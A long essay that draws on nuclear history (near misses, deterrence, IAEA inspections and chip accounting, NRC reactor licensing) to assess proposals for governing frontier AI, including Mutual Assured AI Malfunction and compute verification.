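On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Either could have exploded with about 260 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). As the plane came apart, it pulled out the safety pins on one bomb, which then went through most of the steps of a real drop, including opening its parachute and starting its battery. The bomb did not explode because its arming switch was still set to "safe". The other bomb's parachute failed to open, so its main battery never started. The impact turned its arming switch to "armed", but also damaged the contacts inside.

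Sandia's investigators recorded all this within weeks, so the dispute is about what it means. Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) reports that Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe. An optimist could answer that the switch did exactly what its designers intended, though the same type of switch had failed in other incidents, according to the National Security Archive, and the crash itself had turned the other bomb's switch to the wrong position.

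On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US Navy ships cornered the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and the submarine was extremely hot. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky then calmed down, perhaps at the urging of Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, and the submarine surfaced.

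Historians agree that American ships chased the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis and dropped charges near it, and that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The evidence that its captain, Savitsky, ordered the torpedo readied is mainly the memory of Orlov, who was aboard, and the commander of another submarine on the same mission doubted it. In Arkhipov's own account, from 1997, the danger came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it firing their guns and the captain could have mistaken this for an attack. The evidence is too weak to confirm the popular version, in which three officers voted on whether to fire and only Arkhipov said no.

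On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and called off the alarm within minutes. The screens had shown a simulated attack. The usual explanation is that someone had loaded a training tape into the live system, though exactly how the data reached the screens is less certain. Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, wrote soon afterwards that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

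On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters shot down the Korean airliner, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Soviet investigators later concluded that sunlight on high clouds had set off the alarm.

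The false alarm is well established, but nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. He couldn't launch anything himself. His report would have gone to senior commanders, who could have waited a few minutes for ground radars to confirm it, and the radars would have found nothing. Crediting him with preventing a nuclear war assumes that Soviet leaders would have fired without waiting.

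### Safeguards, deterrence or luck

Rob Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, takes the optimistic view of this history and wants to apply its lessons to AI. The record gives this view some support. Each of the four incidents ended harmlessly, and in at least three of them a safety switch, a second set of sensors, or a trained officer caught a mistake as intended. Leaders on both sides also expected retaliation, which gave them a strong reason to check before firing.

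The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that safeguards can themselves cause accidents, because each one adds parts that interact in ways nobody planned. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the Air Force hurriedly turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba to improve its warning of an attack. On 28 October 1962, the radar's operators reported a missile heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon, and they had confused the two. In 1979, a simulation again caused a false warning, which suggests that the organisation had learned little from the first mistake.

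Benoît Pelopidas, a French scholar of nuclear history, argues that some outcomes are due to luck in a strict sense, because neither the safeguards nor anyone's intentions explain them. The damaged contacts in the second Goldsboro bomb may be an example. He thinks officials and scholars who leave luck out of the history become overconfident about the next crisis.

Much of the disagreement is about whether people like Petrov count as safeguards. An optimist can say they do, since the Soviet military put an officer there to judge whether an alarm was real. But Petrov said that his colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to obey orders, and that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. If another officer would have passed the alarm on, the outcome depended as much on who was on duty as on having an officer there to judge the alarm.

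The long absence of nuclear war can't settle the question. If the yearly risk p stays constant, the formula that Engels and colleagues used for repeated rounds of AI supervision, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance of n years without nuclear war. For 80 years the results are:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 45 per cent |
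| 3 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 2 per cent |

Eighty years without nuclear war are therefore good evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the risk was 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Someone who thought those two figures equally likely in 1945 should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. At 1 per cent a year, a nuclear war in the next 80 years is more likely than not, while at 0.1 per cent the chance is about 8 per cent.

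The near misses add some information, but only if we guess how close each came. If each of the four had a one-in-ten chance of ending in a nuclear explosion, there would still be about a two-in-three chance that none of them did.

Officials have nevertheless treated the absence of accidental detonations as proof of safety. In the mid-1970s a review of the US stockpile found that nobody could predict how likely some weapons were to explode in certain kinds of accident. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that further studies and gradual improvements were acceptable because there had been no accidental detonation. Experts at Sandia found this disturbing and identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but the four types remained a concern afterwards.

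### AI in the warning system

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in decisions to launch nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Leaders also have selfish reasons to keep that decision for themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that voters would punish a democratic leader who gave it to a machine, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up power.

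The agreement doesn't cover much of what went wrong in the near misses. Petrov and the NORAD officers had to judge whether a warning was real, not whether to launch, and governments could use AI for that judgement without breaking any promise about launches. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI will leave commanders less time for judgement and that people under stress tend to trust a machine over themselves. An officer who trusted the warning system over himself in 1983 would probably have reported an attack.

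Russia may already have automated more of its launch process than the United States has. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Russia has reportedly kept a semi-automatic Soviet system called Perimeter. If an attack cuts off the leadership, the system bypasses the normal chain of command and gives lower levels the authority to launch.

### Presidents and heads of AI companies

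Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the president's authority with that of the heads of frontier AI developers, such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. In both cases one person can make a decision that affects millions, and she thinks the nuclear analogy usefully draws attention to that danger. But a president authorises a particular attack, which could kill people within half an hour, whereas the head of a company releases a model, which causes harm later if other people use it for something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

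Nuclear codes and locks make the launch of weapons that could kill millions of people depend on one valid order, so it is worth spending a great deal to protect that order. AI safeguards have a different task, because every user can give a model orders once a company releases it. The closest equivalent to a launch order is the company's decision to release the model. The US nuclear system is a poor guide for that decision because nobody has the power to veto the president.

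Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, explains why that gap is likely to persist. He divides nuclear safeguards into three kinds and applies them to armed forces that use AI. The first kind verifies that an order is genuine, and the second limits the damage if part of the system is compromised. Commanders welcome both because they protect their control. The third kind checks whether the order itself is sound, for example by requiring a second person to agree, and commanders often resist it. The head of a company would probably feel the same about needing someone else's signature to release a model. Torges also points out that soldiers can question or refuse an order, while a fully automated force that always obeyed would have nobody who could refuse as Arkhipov did.

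### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response that would make it not worth taking. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough missiles, many of them on submarines, that those surviving a surprise attack could destroy the attacker. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. It depends on each side believing that the other could and would strike back, and on each being able to tell when it is under attack.

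*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an AI version of mutual assured destruction, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It argues that a government has reason to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival might lose control of the system, or keep control and dominate everyone else. The government can therefore threaten to sabotage the project, with anything from covert interference in the model's training to missile strikes on data centres. If every major power expects such sabotage, the paper argues, none will try to build superintelligence alone. It also argues that sabotage is easy enough that the major powers are already in this situation.

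Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under this scheme a government would have to attack first, before its rival finished. That is closer to the preventive war some American generals wanted in the 1940s than to the later nuclear standoff.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that governments share the beliefs the scheme requires. Each would have to take superintelligence seriously, expect rivals to act against a project, and expect that action to either succeed or end in total war. What counts as superintelligence is also less clear than what counts as a bomb. Even though everyone knew what a bomb was, North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

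Governments may also fail to see how far a rival has progressed. In 1949 aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet bomb test, and some senior Americans still didn't believe the test had happened. The Modern War Institute expects no equivalent way to detect superintelligence. Mowshowitz adds that sabotage might gain only a few months, that missile strikes on data centres could start a full-scale war, and that the rewards for hiding a project would be immense.

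*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates several of these objections. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell one another in advance which steps they would take and in what order, to build data centres far from cities, and to let rivals see more of what happens inside them. They also want a clear distinction between projects that threaten other countries and ordinary uses of AI. They concede that setting thresholds and watching rival projects are open-ended problems without a purely technical solution. But they consider the alternatives worse, because rivals can't reliably verify a pause and one country's attempt at a monopoly would provoke the others.

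These replies address escalation better than visibility. A strike on a remote data centre would kill fewer people, and a government that had announced its limits would be less likely to face a surprise response. But inspectors who could see enough to reassure a rival would also learn what to sabotage. The Baruch Plan had much the same problem with Soviet sites in 1946. A government might also mistake an ordinary training run for an attempt at superintelligence, much as Soviet satellites registered sunlight as missiles. It would have more than ten minutes to check, though, because training a large model takes weeks or months.

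## Nuclear non-proliferation and inspection as a model for AI

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled for a more modest arrangement. Countries kept their own nuclear plants, most promised not to build a bomb, and international inspectors checked that they complied. An "IAEA for AI" would copy this arrangement, with advanced chips in place of uranium and plutonium.

### The bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It lets the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire them and accepts inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without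 Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and any member can leave with three months' notice.

The IAEA is older than the NPT. It uses safeguards, which consist of accounting, inspection and monitoring, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the agency's first safeguards rules, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. The NPT greatly enlarged the job by requiring members without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because every bomb needs one or the other and both are rare and radioactive, which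 makes them unusually easy to track.

### How accounting reveals a diversion

A country first declares what it has. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the itemised list that each facility submits, which gives the type of material, the quantity, the exact location and the form, such as pellets, powder or gas. Inspectors then check whether the amounts add up:

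missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors judge the result against the "significant quantity", roughly enough material to make one bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 200 kg, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. It should have 210 kg left, but the inspectors measure 202 kg, so 8 kg, or one significant quantity, is missing. Whether that points to theft depends on how accurate the measurements are. If the combined error is typically about 2 kg (one standard deviation), chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 30,000 times. If the typical error is 6 kg, chance would produce one about once in 11 times.

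Large plants are therefore a problem. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA makes up for this with seals and cameras. If the seal on a store is intact and the camera shows that nobody went in, the last measurement of its contents is still valid.

A plant could also make its accounts balance by replacing stolen material with dummies. If it has 100 cans, each holding 1 kg of plutonium, and swaps eight of them, an inspector who tests 25 cans at random has a 91 per cent chance of picking at least one dummy. Baker lists simple tests, such as counting cans, measuring them with a tape and tipping them to feel their weight, along with radiation detectors and laboratory samples.

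Declarations are useful even when they are false, because a liar has to keep many details consistent. The IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but Baker recounts that the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and that Syria stopped the deliveries after the suspected reactor building was destroyed.

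### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty. Inspections are not the only reason the number stayed low. Many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead, and others found the project too expensive. But without inspections, each of those countries would have had more reason to worry about what its neighbours were doing.

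In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre and found nothing wrong with the nuclear material Iraq had declared there. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a secret uranium enrichment programme, part of it in other buildings at the same site. Inspectors had missed it earlier because the original system covered only what Iraq chose to declare.

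The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit almost any location at short notice. Inspectors can also swab surfaces for unexplained particles of uranium or plutonium. However, the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

Baker finds no known major failure of inspections in countries where the Additional Protocol was in force. This is encouraging, but an undetected weapons programme would not count as a known failure. Countries that volunteer for stricter inspections are also probably the least likely to cheat.

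In North Korea, inspectors found evidence that the country had misreported its plutonium work, but other governments could not use it to stop the country from building a bomb. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Part of any batch of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so chemists can estimate when the batch was separated, and the IAEA's samples suggested several operations over several years. North Korea refused to let the IAEA inspect two suspected waste sites. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

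Iran is the current test of nuclear inspection. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and Murphy reported on 19 November that Iran had not let inspectors back into those sites since (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). More strikes followed in the war that began in February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 that inspectors have never seen. The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

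The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, dating from 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kg. At 60 per cent enrichment, that stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can't establish how much there is now or where it is. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but outsiders now know less about the material than before. A government that sabotaged a rival's data centres would probably lose track of its chips in the same way.

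Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* while the first strikes were under way. He pointed out that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". He drew the lesson for AI that inspectors can establish the facts but can't make governments agree on what to do about them. He still likes the idea of an IAEA for AI.

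### The treaty after its 2026 conference

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 they failed for an unprecedented third time in a row to agree on a final document, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026). The main dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and also objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. A paragraph on North Korea's weapons had already been removed, apparently because Russia objected.

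Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should stop focusing on regional disputes, since these also caused the failures of 2015 and 2022. But the dispute over disarmament is older and concerns the treaty's central bargain. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five recognised nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations, the draft also lost a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons.

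The failure has no direct legal effect. Members still have to accept inspections, and the next conference is in 2031. The danger is that countries without the bomb will gradually stop seeing the treaty as fair. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found in November that members were still divided on disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, all three parts of the bargain.

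An AI treaty could easily have the same weakness. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. Countries would gain access to chips by accepting inspections, as they gain access to reactor technology under the NPT. But the United States and its allies would control the supply, and other countries would reasonably ask what those suppliers had promised in return.

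### Counting chips

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues set out the main case for treating compute as the counterpart of fissile material. They argue that large concentrations of chips are hard to hide, inspectors can count chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, and very few companies make them. In Belfield's comparison of the two supply chains, each item on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. For example, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need.

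Proposals from recent years combine into a system much like nuclear accounting:

1. The manufacturer gives every advanced chip a unique identity and enters it in an international registry.
2. Sellers check who their customers are, and the registry records each change of owner. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want this chain of custody to run from the factory to the final user.
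3. Data-centre operators confidentially declare all their hardware. Krawec models this on the IAEA's itemised lists, and rates it as not very feasible for now because no international body has the power to demand it.
4. Inspectors visit and compare the chips with the registry. Between visits they could ask for a live video tour, or for the owner to send back a particular chip at short notice, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests.
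5. Inspectors check what the chips are computing.

Counting chips is easier than weighing plutonium. If a data centre should have 57,000 chips and inspectors find 56,200, 800 are missing, and nobody has to argue about measurement error. Checking what the chips compute is harder, because a company could carry out a forbidden training run without moving any of them, and even a perfect inventory would not reveal it. The closest nuclear equivalent is an enrichment plant, where the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to check what comes out.

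One proposal for this, which Belfield describes, is to send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared job. Another proposal is to record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors keep only a "hash" of this traffic, a short code that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. The operator would later have to show that its declared work produces traffic with the same hash.

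*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes ordinary data-centre inspections as possible today, though they need a lot of staff and don't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which combine surprise visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

Baker estimates that inspecting chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less, provided the rules cover only very large training runs. He also expects secrecy concerns to be manageable, if engineers can develop ways to check a chip's work without revealing it. Nearly all countries disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Baker recommends setting up a weak inspection system early and strengthening it later, because every strong nuclear system grew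 out of a weaker one. Iraq is a good example, although governments strengthened inspections only after a near-disaster there.

### No radiation, and many ordinary uses

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) calls the IAEA "extraordinarily successful" but argues that its methods would fail for AI. Inspectors can discover secret nuclear work from a speck of dust because bomb materials leave measurable traces, whereas AI is essentially software. Belfield replies that only the finished model is intangible. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, and inspectors can monitor that process.

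The reply is convincing for very large data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what outsiders could see of data centres of different sizes, measured in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 of them uses about 10 megawatts and typically needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

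These traces are also easier to erase than nuclear ones. Uranium particles can stay in a building long after the work has stopped, but once a training run is over and the operator has wiped the machines, there may be nothing left for inspectors to find.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear regime is in effect an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. It argues that chips don't meet this condition, because smugglers already take large numbers to China and Chinese companies may eventually make equally good ones. Many more people also want chips than ever wanted plutonium, because AI is useful in most of the economy.

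A limit that applies only to the largest training runs would leave nearly all of those people unaffected. Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. Ordinary uses still make cheating harder to detect, because a secret AI data centre uses electricity much as a cryptocurrency mine does, and the United States alone has at least 137 large mines.

Koopmanschap and Barten also show how much smuggling and poor records matter. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A similar gap in plutonium records would be bad, because 8 kg is enough to cause alarm. For AI, the gap might be tolerable if a dangerous training run needed several hundred thousand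 chips in one place, but not if it needed a few thousand.

The two technologies also differ in what a country gains by cheating. According to AI Frontiers, even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually. This partly helps the case for AI controls, because keeping a cheating country a year behind may still be worthwhile, whereas a nuclear regime that lets one bomb through has failed. AI would be more like nuclear weapons if superintelligence gave its first owner a lasting advantage, which AI Frontiers concedes is possible.

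### Copied weights and shrinking requirements

Supporters of an IAEA for AI want controls to begin before training, because nobody can recall model weights once they have been stolen or published. Belfield would require developers to assess the risks before training and to protect the weights against theft. In 2024, he reported that no company met the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop organised criminals and disloyal employees. Without much better security, a treaty controlling chips would only delay the spread of each new model.

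Rising efficiency is a more basic problem, because it affects training as well. Nuclear inspectors have used the same significant quantities for decades, since the physics of a bomb doesn't change. A significant quantity of compute would be "a moving target" (PRCP, 2024), because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

The proposals already disagree about where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list strict limits on a single training run that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of a thousand. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. If it manages 40 per cent of that in practice, a hidden data centre would reach each limit after these times:

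| Limit on one training run | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 10²⁷ operations | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |

Satellites become unreliable at detecting sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips. Inspectors could still enforce the highest limit fairly well, because a site small enough to escape notice would need many years to exceed it. But they could not enforce the lowest, which a site with 1,000 chips would reach in a month. Each tenfold gain in efficiency lets a tenth as many chips train an equally capable model in the same time, so a limit that is safe today will have to come down towards the levels that inspectors can't enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its operator actively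 hid it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel regularly revise the limit, lowering it whenever a model reaches a given standard with less compute than before. This keeps the rule up to date but doesn't help anyone find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten's proposal to track chips from the factory is a better answer. If inspectors know where every new chip went, they don't need satellites to find even small data centres. Only chips sold before tracking began would remain hidden, and those will wear out or become obsolete within years, while plutonium lasts for millennia. This is a strong argument for starting a registry early, even before governments agree on any limit.

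### Disagreement about the danger

Governments knew what a nuclear weapon could do when they negotiated the NPT. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that fear of one was distracting people from harms already happening. Belfield sees "a remarkable degree of agreement" among the main governments that frontier AI could threaten national security. He admits that scientists have not reached a consensus about future models, and expects independent safety tests to supply the evidence.

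Testing can settle some of this, such as whether a model helps people break into computers, but it is less likely to settle whether a future system would escape human control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, and that no method of examining an AI system is yet as widely accepted. The American and Chinese governments have come closer since 2023, as their agreement on an AI safety channel shows, but letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre is much harder than agreeing that AI is dangerous.

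### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the dispute as a warning for anyone designing limits on AI. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Each additional inspection was also an opportunity to spy.

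A rough calculation shows why experts could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Seven inspections would have a 53 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and three would have a 27 per cent chance. Seismology can't determine what risk of missing every test is acceptable.

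Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. He argues that solving one problem would tend to worsen another. Closer monitoring would reassure each government but also reveal more of its secrets. Hiding those secrets would leave more doubt, which domestic opponents could use to demand still more monitoring. Better AI tools for analysing the data would detect more cheating but also reveal more about the other side's legitimate activities.

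Methods such as hashed traffic records are meant to break this link, and if they work, they would give AI inspectors an advantage over the seismologists of 1963. But both governments would first have to want the agreement. Daley thinks they might want it if each feared a surprise more than it valued secrecy. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

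The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which required them. It banned only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from a distance. The two countries then carried out more than a thousand tests underground. An AI treaty that covered only data centres visible from space would give developers a similar reason to train their models in smaller ones.

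## Licensing nuclear power plants

A government can regulate the reactors in its own country without a rival country's agreement. In the United States, a company must convince a regulator that a nuclear power plant is safe before running it. Supporters of AI regulation like this model because the regulator can refuse a license before anyone gets hurt. Opponents point out that American companies started very few new reactors after the 1970s and kept burning coal, which also kills people.

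### How a reactor gets its licence

The Atomic Energy Act requires a licence for civilian nuclear plants and lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set the safety standards, according to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*. Nearly all the American plants now running needed two separate approvals:

1. The company applies for a construction permit. The NRC requires a preliminary safety analysis of the design, a report on the plant's effects on the environment, and financial information.
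2. The NRC grants the permit once it is satisfied with the safety of the design and the suitability of the site. The company may then build the plant but not run it.
3. The company submits a final safety analysis and applies for an operating licence, which the NRC can still refuse.

Since 1989, companies have been able to apply instead for a combined licence, which covers construction and, under certain conditions, operation, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*.

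*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites two numerical limits. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to certain other risks of death that people already face, and a design should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses these as goals rather than limits. Its licensing decisions depend mostly on detailed engineering rules, such as those for backup power, and on whether those rules give reasonable assurance of adequate protection for the public.

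Engineers multiply the chances of separate failures to estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and each of two emergency pumps fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the reactor loses its cooling once in 10 million years. If a single fault also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, the reactor loses its cooling about once in a million years. In 1975, according to the NRC, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire by using a lit candle to check for air leaks. The fire burned through cables for several safety systems, including systems meant to back each other up.

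The historical record is worse than the goal. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and accidents have destroyed or badly damaged at least five cores (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. This record is a reason to treat the calculations for a modern American plant with caution. It doesn't refute them, because many of those reactor-years involved older designs or weaker regulators.

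### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. During the 1960s a growing number of critics said its rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant location and environmental protection were too weak. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should do the two jobs. President Ford signed the law that split the AEC on 11 October 1974, and the NRC and a separate energy research agency opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025).

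In 1979 a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived at the NRC after the split. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC.

This lesson applies to AI fairly easily, because it depends more on officials' incentives than on physics. A government that wants its AI companies to beat a rival's has a motive to approve their models, so the officials who judge safety should not also be responsible for helping those companies compete.

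### What Three Mile Island changed

On 28 March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close, so when it went out, the operators wrongly concluded that the valve had closed. They also believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held in nearly all the radioactive material, and later studies found no clear increase in cancer nearby.

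The same type of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators noticed in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wanted it to send other plants new instructions, but the company had not done so before the accident.

The Kemeny commission concluded that the NRC had focused too much on large equipment failures and too little on operators and small faults. The NRC then issued no new operating licences for nearly a year. It demanded clearer instruments, better training and evacuation plans, and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to examine other companies' plants and circulates reports of failures. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

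American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output around 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. Companies also had commercial reasons to improve reliability, but the stricter rules evidently didn't prevent plants from running well once they were built.

### Why reactors became so expensive

The rules made reactors more expensive to build, especially when rule changes during construction forced workers to redo finished parts. The two-step process also meant that a company could spend billions before it knew whether it could run the plant. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion, compared with an original estimate of under $100 million. After Three Mile Island, operators needed a workable evacuation plan, but local and state officials refused to take part in one for Shoreham, and the plant never supplied power commercially.

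Delay makes a plant more expensive even if nothing else changes. Suppose a company borrows $4 billion at 10 per cent interest and spends it evenly during construction. By the end, the company owes about $5.1 billion if the plant takes 5 years to build and about $7.5 billion if it takes 12.

But regulation is only part of the explanation. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus studied 349 reactors in seven countries in a 2016 paper. They found that the cost per kilowatt roughly tripled among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before Three Mile Island. In South Korea, which also licenses its reactors, costs fell. South Korea built many similar plants one after another, while American companies ordered many different designs.

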